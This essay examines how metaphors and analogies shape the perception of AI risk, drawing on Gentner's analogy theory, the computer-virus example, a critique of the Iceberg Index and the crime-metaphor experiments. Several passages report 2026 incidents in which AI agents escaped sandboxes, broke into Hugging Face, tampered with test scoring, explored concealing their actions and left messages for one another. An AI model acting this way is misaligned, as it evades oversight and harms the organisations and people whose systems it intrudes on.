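# How Metaphors and Framings Shape the Perception of AI Risk, and How New Technologies Come to Be Judged as Old Ones

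## What metaphors, analogies, frames and categories do

People usually describe an unfamiliar technology in terms of something they already know. Early users of the internet called it a superhighway and later spoke of surfing it. People have compared artificial intelligence (AI) to many more things, including a tool, a brain, an alien, autocomplete and a nuclear weapon. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of such comparisons and their use in policy, lists 55. Psychologists, philosophers of science, communication researchers and lawyers have all studied how these descriptions affect listeners' judgement. The question matters for AI because few of the people who must form a view of its risks can inspect the systems themselves.

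In any such comparison the familiar thing is the *base*, which lends its features, and the thing that needs explaining is the *target*.

### One technology, four descriptions

Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion make pictures from written requests after training on very large collections of existing pictures.

An illustrator who calls AI a thief is using a **metaphor**. She speaks of the target (AI) as if it were the base (a thief), without saying which features she means to carry over. Thieves take things without permission, profit from it, deserve punishment, and deprive the owner of what they took. The last feature plainly doesn't apply to a picture, but the word still stings. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked some 12,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and found "thief" among the 20 dominant metaphors. George Lakoff and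 Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that metaphor organises thought as well as speech: people who talk of spending and saving time also plan their days as if time were money. If they are right, the thief metaphor helped form the illustrator's opinion, or her listener's, as well as expressing it.

An **analogy** is an explicit comparison. Someone who makes one claims that the target shares certain relations with the base, and draws a conclusion from them. According to the Institute for Law & AI, plaintiffs in class actions over image generators argued that these programs are in essence sophisticated collage tools, which store compressed copies of the training pictures and mash them together. If so, copyright law ought to treat the output much as it treats a collage. Critics replied that current models store no such copies. They instead compared the model to an art inspector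 who takes every possible measurement of a painting, and on that comparison training either falls outside copyright or counts as fair use. The critics had found a *disanalogy*, a difference between the base and the target that matters to the conclusion. Because the plaintiffs had spelled out their comparison, it was much easier to challenge than a word like "thief".

A **frame** is a way of presenting an issue that makes some of its aspects, causes and remedies more prominent than others. It doesn't have to compare the issue to anything else. One newspaper can cover an image generator as a story about illustrators who lose commissions, another as a story about small shops that can now afford pictures, and both can be accurate. Readers of the first story will think about consent and pay, while readers of the second will think about price. People confuse frames with metaphors because many metaphors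 also frame an issue.

A **category** is a class of things that share some property, together with the expectations or rules that people attach to its members. A regulator who classes the image generator as a product means this literally, and product-safety law then applies without further argument. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that this category fits AI systems well, because product-safety law does not address risks that arise during development and has trouble with harms to fundamental rights that are hard to describe as harms to consumers. *Misclassification* means placing a new thing in a familiar category whose rules depend on a property that the new thing lacks. It is related to what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake.

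Metaphors, analogies, frames and categories are not sharply separated. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, admits that analogy and metaphor are difficult to tell apart and settles for distinguishing them by how explicit they are. The same phrase can also change from one kind to another. "Collage tool" might start as an insult, become an argument in a court filing and, if a judge accepts it, end up as a category that people can use without remembering the original comparison.

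### How a comparison yields a conclusion

People who hear that a battery is like a reservoir understand that both store potential energy and release it to provide power, and do not conclude that batteries are wet. The psychologist Dedre Gentner argues in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that the comparison depends on this similarity rather than on the number of features the two share, so making the reservoir cylindrical, like a battery, would not improve the analogy.

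Her theory divides a person's knowledge of the base into attributes and relations. An attribute describes one object: the sun is yellow. A relation connects two or more: the planet revolves around the sun. The listener pairs each object $b_i$ of the base with an object $t_i$ of the target and then follows three rules:

1. Drop the attributes of the base objects.
2. Try to keep the relations, so that $R(b_i, b_j)$ becomes $R(t_i, t_j)$.
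3. Among the relations, prefer those that belong to a connected system, in which *higher-order* relations such as "causes" tie the simpler ones together. Gentner calls this preference *systematicity*.

In the analogy "the atom is like the solar system", the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet. Listeners ignore the sun's yellow color but carry over the whole chain "the sun attracts the planet, and this causes the planet to revolve around it". Systematicity also explains why they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planet but not the fact that it is hotter. The two relations have exactly the same form, but temperature has no part in the system of force, mass and orbit.

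The same preference explains much of the persuasive force of comparisons. Gentner's other example is "heat is like water", said about a warm house in winter. The listener knows that a vessel of water may have a lid and that a punctured vessel leaks. Only the leak carries over to heat, because it is the causal item, and a person who thinks of heat as leaking is already somewhat inclined to look for holes. When the familiar case links a danger to its cause and the cause to a remedy, a listener who accepts one part tends to accept the others.

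Gentner had some evidence for this. Subjects wrote down what they took comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" to mean, and judges who did not know the theory classified each statement as an attribute or a relation. The interpretations contained more relations than attributes, but the same subjects' descriptions of objects did not. Subjects also gave the highest aptness ratings to the comparisons they had interpreted with the most relational material. There are exceptions, such as "she's a giraffe", which conveys only that she is tall. The results also don't show that people believe a comparison when they can write down what it means.

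These three rules do not check whether an inference is true. Gentner designed the theory so that the rules use only the structure of what a person knows and produce candidate inferences that the person still has to judge. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, gives the tests as structural consistency, no conflict with what the person already knows about the target and, where there is a goal, relevance to it. The test of conflict is weak for a new technology because someone who knows almost nothing about the target has little for the inference to conflict with.

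Surface resemblance also affects which base comes to mind. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), who gave people scenarios that paralleled popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to argue by analogy. When the scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when the resemblance lay mainly in the relations. Experts in a field are better at retrieving cases that share only the relations. Non-experts seem likely to compare a new technology to an older one that looks like it, whether or not the two work alike.

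The philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the features in a comparison into a *positive* analogy (features that both things have), a *negative* analogy (features that they do not share) and a *neutral* analogy (features that they might share, but nobody yet knows). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this with the old model of a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. Balls and molecules both have mass, but only balls have colours, and it is at first unknown whether the two have the same cross section when they scatter. Scientists value the neutral analogy most, because each feature in it suggests something to investigate.

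One essential difference can defeat an argument from analogy, however many similarities support it. Hesse gives the example of arguing that the moon might have humans because the Earth does and both are spherical. Bartha lists Hesse's conditions for an acceptable argument: the similarities must include observable ones, the features within each domain must be causally connected, and no essential feature of the base (here, the Earth) may be known to be missing from the target (the moon). The example fails the third condition because humans need an atmosphere and the moon has none.

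These conditions offer guidance but can't prove that an analogy holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has ever formulated an acceptable rule for valid analogical inference. The entry describes nineteenth-century physicists who thought the lines in a spectrum were like the tones of a tuning fork. They searched for years for harmonic patterns among the lines, until quantum theory explained them in an entirely different way. The physicists had treated a neutral item as a positive one. A new technology has a long list of neutral items, and a vivid comparison makes it easy to repeat this mistake.

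### A worked example: the computer virus

On 3 November 1983, Fred Cohen thought of an experiment for a weekly seminar on computer security. Len Adleman proposed the name "virus". The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)* quotes Cohen's definition of a virus as any program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) reports that in five trials on a Unix machine, the virus obtained all system rights in under an hour.

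A biological virus copies itself using a host cell and passes from host to host by contact, much as Cohen's program copied itself using a host program and passed between users who shared software. This is a causal system of the sort Gentner describes, and the analogy carried over remedies as well. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) reasoned that prevention may be infeasible where people want to share widely, and he explicitly said that the biological analogy then leads to cure, which requires detecting the virus and then removing it. Since a cleaned program on a running machine could be reinfected, he suggested isolating a user or a group of users and curing them while everybody else went on working, which amounts to quarantine. He also thought that the mathematics of infectious disease might describe how viruses move through computers.

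Cohen was able to examine one neutral item, whether a few well-connected carriers do most of the spreading. He measured sharing on two systems and found that a small number of users accounted for the vast majority of it. On the larger of the two sharing networks, a virus would spread from a system-level user to 160 others on average, and from an ordinary user to 24. From what he called quite limited data, he concluded that protecting these "social" users would greatly slow an infection. He also wondered whether the same might hold for human disease, an inference from the analogy's target (computers) back to its base (disease).

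The biggest difference between a computer virus and a biological one is that a computer virus has an author. Cohen's took eight hours of expert work, and he dismissed the worry that one might arise spontaneously by comparing it to monkeys at keyboards. An author can be found, punished or deterred, and medicine has no equivalent. Authorship also makes it worth recording who owns which program. Cohen was surprised to find that none of the systems he examined kept any trace of a program's owner when other users ran it.

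A virus writer can also read the test used to detect viruses. Cohen argued that if some procedure $D$ correctly decided whether any given program is a virus, somebody could write a program that runs $D$ on itself and infects others only if $D$ returns "no". If $D$ returns "yes", the program does nothing and so is not a virus; if $D$ returns "no", it spreads. $D$ is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can identify all viruses and only viruses by inspecting programs. A particular virus is easy enough to detect, but its writer can then change it. A doctor's experience with germs would not lead anyone to expect this limit, because germs cannot read the tests used to detect them.

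Calling a program a virus also passes judgement on it. Cohen's definition does not mention harm, and he pointed out that a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, a case he called legitimate. But the SANS Internet Storm Center notes that people now call almost any malicious code a virus, including code that doesn't meet the definition.

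The name "virus" probably makes people think of cure and quarantine sooner than prosecution or redesign, even though engineers can redesign a computer in ways that doctors cannot redesign a body. One remedy Cohen described came from watching the machine's users: administrators should use separate accounts for everyday work, because they tended to try new programs as soon as somebody announced them. Cohen relied on the biological analogy as heavily as anyone, yet he still noticed the people who wrote viruses, the missing records and the careless administrators. An analogy therefore need not limit the thinking of someone who knows the subject well. But a single case cannot show what people would have done if Adleman had said "sabotage", a word that draws attention to the culprit.

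### Four claims, and what would support them

The idea that comparisons shape how people see the risks of AI sounds like one claim. It contains at least four, and any of them could fail while the others stood:

1. People understand an unfamiliar technology through familiar ones.
2. The comparison they use changes the risk they see and the remedy they prefer.
3. A comparison can put the technology in a category whose rules do not fit it.
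4. A different comparison can change what people debate.

People's ability to produce metaphors on request is weak evidence that they understand things through metaphor. Cheng and colleagues received 11,790 usable answers, but they had told participants that people use metaphors to describe abstract concepts and then asked for the best one for how AI works. These metaphors, together with the warmth, competence and human-likeness they implied, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust in AI and slightly less of the variation in willingness to adopt it. The direction of this association is unclear, since somebody who already distrusts AI may pick "thief" for that reason. People's mistakes would be better evidence. If someone understands electric current as flowing water, they should make the mistakes about circuits that the water analogy would lead them to make.

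Testing whether a comparison changes how dangerous people think something is, and what they want done about it, requires experiments. Researchers need to give randomly assigned groups the same facts, vary only the comparison, and measure both judgments. Psychologists did this when they described crime to some readers as a beast and to others as a virus. Researchers also need to measure how large any difference between the groups is, whether it lasts a week, and whether it remains after people hear an opponent's competing comparison.

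Experiments on readers cannot show that a technology has been put in the wrong category. Showing that requires actual cases, and each case has to include the rule being applied, the property the rule depends on, and evidence that the new technology lacks that property. Without all three, "misclassification" may mean only that someone dislikes the rule. The cases also have to include some where the old category fit well and the mistake was insisting that the technology was unprecedented.

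The claim about debate is the hardest to support. Debates change after accidents, elections and new products, and advocates often choose a comparison to suit the debate they already want to have. A historian would need to show that people used the new comparison before the agenda changed, and would also want to find a similar dispute in which the facts changed but the vocabulary did not.

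## The AI iceberg and what it leads people to infer

A small part of an iceberg shows above the water, and a much larger mass of the same ice lies below. Writers on AI have compared several different things to an iceberg, and they don't all want readers to draw the same conclusion.

### What people put under the water

In *From Shocking to Mundane*, written when ChatGPT was still a sensation, Kellis and D'Agostino call chatbots and image generators the tip of the AI iceberg. Under the water they put systems that few people notice, such as those that arrange a social media feed or confirm a customer's identity, and they expect these to spread until AI is as unremarkable as electricity. The reader should conclude that the famous products are a poor guide to the technology as a whole. This conclusion is fairly comfortable, since they hope that public awe will settle into "a sublime indifference".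 Others start from the same tip but put something else beneath it. In *AI Metaphors We Live By*, Furze (2024) quotes a passage from his earlier article *The AI Iceberg: Understanding ChatGPT*, in which the hidden part is the tangle of connections inside the model.

The newsletter essay *The Titanic Disaster and the Conundrum of AI Safety* compares the development of AI to the ship's last voyage. The people in charge wanted speed and status, the lookout had no binoculars, and by the time anyone saw the ice, the ship was too large and moving too fast to turn. A reader will probably conclude that developers should slow down and watch more carefully while they can still change course. People also compare AI itself to the iceberg and society to a ship that can survive damage to one compartment but not to several at once. In these stories, how late the crew saw the ice matters much more than how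 much of it was hidden.

In 2026 the image appeared in cybersecurity, after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of companies' test environments. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Bastien Eymery of the security company Manifold compared the companies' disclosures to an iceberg. Manifold had collected 59 public incidents, and only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, while 12% gave the exact model and version. Eymery was describing missing details of known incidents, but readers can easily extend the image to incidents that no outsider has heard of. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of such incidents. In this use, the iceberg stands for the record of AI misbehaviour, and people infer that most of it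 remains hidden.

In the most elaborate use of the metaphor, *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) turn the iceberg into a statistic about the American labour market. They put AI in computing jobs above the waterline and the office, financial and professional work that AI could technically do below it. They want governments to conclude that anyone who watches only the technology sector will underestimate how much work AI could affect.

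### What the tip of a real iceberg reveals

A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the submerged share of an iceberg's volume equals the ratio of the two densities. In kilograms per cubic metre:

$V_{\text{submerged}} / V_{\text{total}} = \rho_{\text{ice}} / \rho_{\text{seawater}} \approx 917 / 1027 \approx 0.89$

About 89% of an iceberg's volume lies under water, so a sailor who sees the part above the surface can infer that the part below is about eight times as large. The inference is safe because a single cause, buoyancy, fixes the ratio for every iceberg.

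Density determines how much of an iceberg is hidden, and nothing about AI corresponds to it. If the iceberg's ratio held for incidents, Manifold's 59 public cases would imply about 480 unseen ones. Mills reported tens of thousands, at least twenty times that number. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because Manifold counted harmful actions that an operator did not intend. The larger figure covers any action that independent evaluators would consider problematic, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, and most of those caused no known harm in the real world. The size of the hidden part therefore depends on what people agree to call an incident.

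The number of incidents also depends on how many tests the companies run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox (a sealed test environment) in 1.5% of runs, in adversarial tests where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, the same model would make 15,000 attempts in a million such runs and 150,000 in ten million. A search of ordinary evaluation records gave a much lower rate. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic scanned 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which nobody could have inferred from those three, because the AI agent it used for the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across these transcripts while gathering material for outside evaluators.

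Most people who say "tip of the iceberg" are not thinking about the density of ice, and may mean only that part of something is hidden. That weaker claim is usually true, but it gives no reason to expect the hidden part to be large or dangerous, which tend to be the points in dispute.

### How the Iceberg Index works

Chopra works at MIT, and his co-authors include researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and members of Utah's AI policy office and North Carolina's legislature. Their report, dated 16 October 2025, builds the index in three steps:

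1. They describe 923 occupations by the skills each requires, using federal data, and match them to 151 million workers in 3,000 counties.
2. They catalogue more than 13,000 AI tools that are already in production. A language model infers from each tool's description which skills it can perform. The researchers used 600 occupations as examples for the model, kept 300 for validation and reviewed the results by hand.
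3. They weight each skill in an occupation by its importance, its prevalence and how far AI can automate it. This gives the occupation a score between 0 and 100%, and wages and employment then turn the scores into a figure for a state or for the country.

A skill counts as automatable if a language model can use an existing tool to perform the relevant tasks. The measure leaves out robots. If automatable skills make up a fifth of the value of a bookkeeper's $50,000 job, the exposed total rises by $10,000, even though the bookkeeper may well keep the job.

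Chopra and colleagues' Surface Index, which covers computing and technology occupations, is 2.2% of US wage value, or about $211 billion. Their Iceberg Index is 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion, which they describe as five times larger.

The paper never says outright whether the 11.7% includes the visible 2.2%. It says the larger figure comes from applying the method to administrative, financial and professional occupations "beyond the technology sector", and it calls the hidden mass five times the size of the visible part, which suggests two separate amounts. But it also says that finance and technology dominate Virginia's score on the larger index, which could not be true if that index left technology out, so inclusion is somewhat more likely. If the 2.2% is included, the hidden part is 9.5% of wage value, only a little over four times the tip, and the tip is 19% of the whole. If the two figures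 are separate, total exposure is 13.9% and the tip is 16% of the whole. The tip of a real iceberg is 11% of the whole.

The 2.2%, which Chopra and colleagues call "visible AI adoption", also measures the same overlap of skills and tools rather than adoption. It covers only the jobs where other evidence suggests that people use AI most. Their waterline therefore separates technology jobs from other jobs, and some publicly visible AI use falls below it. They mention two such cases themselves, IBM's cuts to human resources staff and Salesforce's freeze on hiring for non-technical roles.

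The smaller figure may also include pay that isn't exposed to AI. The paper's conclusion states that technology *occupations* represent 2.2% of wage value, which would be the whole pay of the people in them. Dividing $211 billion by the 1.9 million workers the paper mentions gives about $111,000 each, which looks like a full salary. If the figure does count full salaries, the fivefold comparison sets all the pay of one group against the exposed part of another group's pay.

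The paper's best check against real behaviour also concerns the Surface Index. When states are sorted into three equal groups by Surface Index, and again by how much people there use Anthropic's Claude, 69% land in the same group both times. Chance would give about a third, so this is decent evidence for the Surface Index. The paper reports no such check for the larger index, and it acknowledges that AI use in technology jobs may not predict adoption elsewhere. It also describes the larger index both as an upper bound, because it assumes that a skill AI has shown in one occupation transfers to others, and as a conservative estimate, because it counts only tools already in production.

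The figures for individual states show how little the tip reveals:

| State | Surface Index | Iceberg Index | Estimate from the national ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 1.3% | 11.6% | 6.9% |
| Virginia | 3.6% | 12.48% | 19.1% |

The last column multiplies each state's Surface Index by 5.3, the national ratio of 11.7 to 2.2. An official who did this would think Virginia almost three times as exposed as Tennessee, when the two are nearly level. Chopra and colleagues similarly warn that states with small technology sectors may overlook their office work. A state's rank by GDP accounts for 35% of the variation in its rank on the Surface Index, but only 4% on the Iceberg Index. This is probably the most useful finding in the report, and it fits badly with the name, because if exposure behaved like an iceberg, the Surface Index would be enough to estimate the total.

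### From exposed wages to lost jobs

*The Iceberg Index*, Project Iceberg's page of frequently asked questions, answers "No" to the question of whether the index predicts job loss. A score of 12% means that AI overlaps with skills worth 12% of an occupation's wage value, "not 12% of jobs". The team adds that the index does not model employers' decisions, regulation, economic incentives or social acceptance.

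Several established outlets reported a share of wage value as a share of workers or jobs, and an overlap of skills as replacement. Smith's *MIT report* (2025), in Fortune, had the headline "AI can already replace nearly 12% of the U.S. workforce". The German technology site heise online claimed in *Iceberg Index* that "AI can already replace 11.7 percent of US workers". The headline of TechRadar's *More job cuts on the way?* referred to "12% of total US jobs market".

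The articles were more careful than their headlines, but not careful enough. Smith explains further down that the figure does not predict that jobs will disappear on any timetable. But the same article says that the research concentrates on jobs where AI costs no more than human labour, which is hard to reconcile with an index that leaves out economic incentives. A short article can describe the index accurately, as TechInformed did when it explained in a few short paragraphs that the index measures technical capability and does not forecast layoffs.

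Journalists might well have turned exposure into replacement even if the index had had a plainer name. In one article, though, the iceberg image seems to have contributed to the mistake. TechRadar contrasted "visible" job losses in technology with "hidden" redundancies in all 50 states, but the study found wages attached to skills that software might be able to perform, not hidden redundancies. An iceberg is ice both above and below the water, so a reader who takes the tip to be layoffs will naturally take the rest to be layoffs too.

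Chopra and colleagues made it easy to mistake the hidden part of the iceberg for job losses. They introduce the tip with more than 100,000 job losses linked to AI in 2025, then say that the hidden mass is five times larger. Elsewhere in the report, they compare the index to a map of earthquake risk, which marks exposure without predicting when anything will happen. That comparison fits their FAQ much better, because people don't assume that a house in an earthquake zone has already fallen down.

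The iceberg metaphor also blurs the difference between what people have not noticed and what has not happened. The underwater part of an iceberg already exists. Some of the unnoticed AI that Kellis and D'Agostino describe existed when they wrote, but much of it was a prediction, and AI's effects on most office jobs in the index are still only possibilities.

### A hazard for the lookout

Sailors have dealt with icebergs for centuries. They post a lookout, mark the ice on a chart, slow down and steer around it. Someone who hears AI compared to an iceberg may carry over these remedies along with the danger, as Gentner's account of analogy would predict. These remedies suit the index well, since Chopra and colleagues offer it to governments as a new instrument for spotting exposure early, so that they can direct training and investment. The paper ends with the hope of turning AI into "a navigable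 transition". Its simulator accepts regulatory choices as an input, but none of the three uses it recommends to policymakers concerns what developers build.

At least three items in the negative analogy between icebergs and AI matter here:

- **An iceberg has no maker.** A captain cannot ask a glacier to stop producing ice. A company can stop training a model, and an OpenAI spokesperson said in September 2026 that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had stronger safeguards, as Free Press Journal reported.
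- **An iceberg does not grow quickly.** It melts as it drifts, so a chart of the ice errs on the safe side as it ages. The Iceberg Index reflects the tools of 2025, and Project Iceberg says plainly that it does not model future capabilities. A different MIT group preferred the image of a "rising tide", according to Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026). A tide at least allows for growth, though it has no maker either.
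- **An iceberg does not react to being observed.** When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, some of them had tried to interfere with the scoring of their test and others had explored ways to conceal what they were doing, as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* recounts. Cohen had noticed something similar about computer viruses, whose writers can study the detector. Here the program under observation did some of the hiding itself.

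Unlike icebergs, people also react to being observed. Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah have begun to use the Iceberg Index in their planning, Smith writes, and if they plan well, fewer of the exposed workers will come to harm.

Each of these differences weakens the advice to keep a better lookout. That advice works when the danger exists independently of the people watching for it and doesn't change much after they see it. Applying it to AI without adjustment misclassifies a product as a natural hazard and comes close to treating the product as inevitable. Lookouts are still useful. Anthropic's search of its transcripts, for example, found real breaches. But someone who thinks only of lookouts will not ask whether a company should have built the system differently or at all.

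*The Titanic Disaster and the Conundrum of AI Safety* blames pride and corporate pressure for the disaster, so its Titanic story draws more attention to the people in charge than the iceberg image alone does. But nobody made the iceberg that sank the Titanic, whereas AI companies create both the technology and its dangers.

### What the image gets right

People who compare AI to an iceberg are right to warn against judging a technology by its best-known product. A person who knew AI only through ChatGPT would have missed the systems that choose what appears in a social media feed. A legislator in Ohio who watched for layoffs among programmers, or for robots in car plants, could overlook the administrative work behind the factories, which accounts for much of the state's exposure to AI. Both mistakes are possible whatever proportion of AI's uses or effects is hidden.

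The iceberg image is most useful as a reason to measure what is hidden, as the incidents of 2026 illustrate. After the Hugging Face break-in, six independent investigators reported that OpenAI's agents had also left messages for one another on ten more websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site. There was more to find, but it was milder than the break-in. By ITPro's account, the agents had not hacked these sites, and what they did was closer to spam. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the matter, said it had so far found nothing else as severe as Hugging Face.

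## Experiments on whether metaphors and frames change judgement

The best-known experiment on metaphor and judgement is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), 485 students at two Californian universities read a paragraph about Addison, a fictional city where reported crimes had risen from 46,177 to more than 55,000 in three years, and murders from 330 to over 500. Everyone saw the same statistics, but half of the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, while the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then asked the students what Addison should do.

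The two psychologists based their prediction on a survey of 28 other people, whom they asked how to deal with a real virus or a real wild animal in a city. Everyone who imagined a virus wanted to trace its source and stop it spreading, while everyone who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. If readers apply these remedies to crime, as Gentner's account of analogy suggests, "beast" should lead to more calls for police and prisons and "virus" to more calls for social reform.

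As predicted, the students' proposals favoured enforcement more often in the beast group (74%) than in the virus group (56%). Enforcement had a majority in both groups, so the metaphor changed only the size of that majority.

### Five versions of one experiment

Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran four more experiments online. The table shows the share of answers that favoured enforcement in each.

| Experiment | Where the metaphor appeared | What people did | Answers counted | Beast | Virus |
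|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several phrases in the report | Proposed a solution | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | One word in the first sentence | Proposed a solution | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | Nowhere (people saw the word beforehand) | Proposed a solution | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | One word in the first sentence | Chose an area to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | One word in the last sentence | Chose an area to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

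In the second experiment, a single word produced nearly as large a gap as several phrases had in the first. Many people had proposed more police, which could mean more arrests or more prevention, so the researchers also asked what a police officer's role was. When they reclassified the ambiguous answers, the gap grew to 22 points (59% against 37%).

The third experiment tested another explanation, that the word "beast" makes people think of hunting and cages whatever it refers to. Participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. The gap between the two groups' answers disappeared, which suggests that people have to apply the word to crime before it affects their answers.

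In the fourth experiment, participants chose one of four areas to look into before advising the city: education, the economy, the police or the prisons. Those who had read the beast metaphor were nearly twice as likely to choose the police or the prisons. If this happens outside the laboratory, an early metaphor could affect which facts people learn next, and so its influence could grow.

Moving the metaphor to the last sentence removed the effect, even though participants then read it just before they answered. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think an early metaphor guides how people interpret the rest of the report. Somebody thinking about infection would understand phrases such as "defense systems have weakened" differently from somebody thinking about an attack. Fewer than 200 people took part in each of the last two experiments, and with groups that small, chance can easily produce an effect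 in one and none in the other. But the difference between the two results was statistically significant, so the explanation is somewhat credible.

When the researchers asked students in the first experiment to underline the part of the report that had influenced them most, only 15 (3%) underlined the metaphor, and the vast majority underlined the statistics. In the later experiments, between 7% and 15% chose the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that its influence is covert. This goes a little further than the evidence, because they had asked for the *most* influential part, and a student who gave some weight to the metaphor but more to the murder rate would have been right to underline the murder rate. A gap of 17 or 18 points also suggests that most students would have given the same kind of answer after reading either version.

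*Metaphors We Think With* also compares the metaphors' effect with that of political affiliation. Across the four online experiments, 48% of Republicans' answers favoured enforcement, against 40% of other participants' answers. The gap between the two metaphors in the second and fourth experiments was about twice that 8-point difference. If one word in a newspaper report really influenced people more than party loyalty, professional writers would have a lot of power over public policy.

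### Four experiments that found nothing

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) offered people a list of policies to choose from and again found an effect. The list, in its longest form, had five items:

- more street patrols
- longer prison sentences
- reformed education and after-school programmes
- more economic welfare and jobs
- neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach

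They counted patrols, prison and neighbourhood watch as enforcement, and the other two as reform.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, used this list to test the claim more thoroughly. They added a third version of the report that called crime a "problem", to compare each metaphor with a plainer word. They also wrote versions without the supporting phrases about weakened defences. In their first two experiments, people ranked the policies before and after reading the report, so the researchers could see whether anyone changed their mind.

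The first experiment was in Dutch, with 253 people in the Netherlands, and replaced Addison with the real city of Almere. The other three took place in the United States, with 259, 252 and 1,026 people. None of the four showed an effect of metaphor. Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0 (the top two choices were both reform) to 2 (both were enforcement). In the largest experiment, the average scores were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". The supporting phrases made no difference either.

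People did rank enforcement higher after reading, whichever version they read. The Dutch average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and the American one from 0.75 to 1.15. Steen and colleagues conclude that reading about crime makes people favour enforcement. They may be right, but the first ranking concerned crime in the country's top ten cities and the second concerned one city where crime was rising fast, so people may have changed their answers because the question changed. The researchers also write that all the versions led readers to prefer enforcement, but the American scores do not support this. Three of the five policies counted as enforcement, so a person who picked two at random would score 1.2 on average, slightly more than the Americans scored after reading.

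A failure to find an effect means little if the experiment was too small to detect it. Steen and colleagues calculated that their first three experiments each had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. So they ran a fourth, with more than the 967 people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. Their results are therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but much weaker evidence against an effect of a few percentage points.

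### A dispute about neighbourhood watch

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied to their critics that opinion had changed since their first studies. In 2011, 35 people rated the neighbourhood watch option at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). In 2014, 242 people rated it at 37. Ratings of the other four policies barely changed. If neighbourhood watch now counted as reform, the critics had misclassified one of the most popular answers as enforcement.

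They combined the relevant part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own, for a total of 876 people. These were their first choices:

| First choice | Beast readers | Virus readers |
|---|---|---|
| Street patrols | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Prison sentences | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Neighbourhood watch and outreach | 20.3% | 31.6% |
| Education | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| Economic welfare and jobs | 23.9% | 17.9% |

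If neighbourhood watch counts as enforcement, 54% of people who read the beast metaphor and 61% of those who read the virus metaphor chose enforcement. Thibodeau, Iyiewaure and Boroditsky (2015) acknowledge in *Metaphors Affect Reasoning*, a shorter account of the same work, that this is the reverse of their earlier finding. If neighbourhood watch counts as reform, 34.0% and 29.6% chose enforcement, and the effect is again in the predicted direction.

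The word people read clearly affected how often they chose neighbourhood watch, since a gap of 11 points in a sample of this size is very unlikely to be chance. It is less clear whether this supports the theory, because a reader could see the watch as enforcement and the outreach included in the same option as reform. The result for economic welfare and jobs runs against the theory, because virus readers chose this typical reform policy less often than beast readers did. However, that difference was not significant by the strict standard the researchers applied to each policy.

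The statistical case for the recoded result is weaker than it first appears. A direct comparison of 34.0% with 29.6% gives a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the metaphor made no difference) of about 0.16, well above the customary limit of 0.05. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported 0.041, from a regression that adjusted for age, sex and politics and allowed the metaphor to affect men and women differently. In such a model, the coefficient for the metaphor normally describes only the reference group, here women. The estimate for men is almost zero. However, the difference between the sexes was not significant, so the data do not establish that women are more easily influenced.

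Thibodeau and Boroditsky handled the ambiguity better in a further experiment with 521 people, which dropped the ambiguous option and offered only patrols and education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of people who read the beast version and 53.4% of those who read the virus version. The reported p-value of 0.039 came from testing whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. But the published percentages imply that more people read the beast version than the virus version, so if most people prefer patrols anyway, more than half of the answers would be expected to match even if the metaphor had no effect. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08.

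This result is still in the predicted direction, and a true effect of that size would be hard to confirm. An experiment would need about 660 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 7.6 points, more than any experiment in the dispute had. Thibodeau later reanalysed the critics' data and again reported effects of metaphor, though he and the critics were still arguing over the same few experiments. The metaphor most likely has an effect of about five to eight points on this question, although an effect of zero is still possible.

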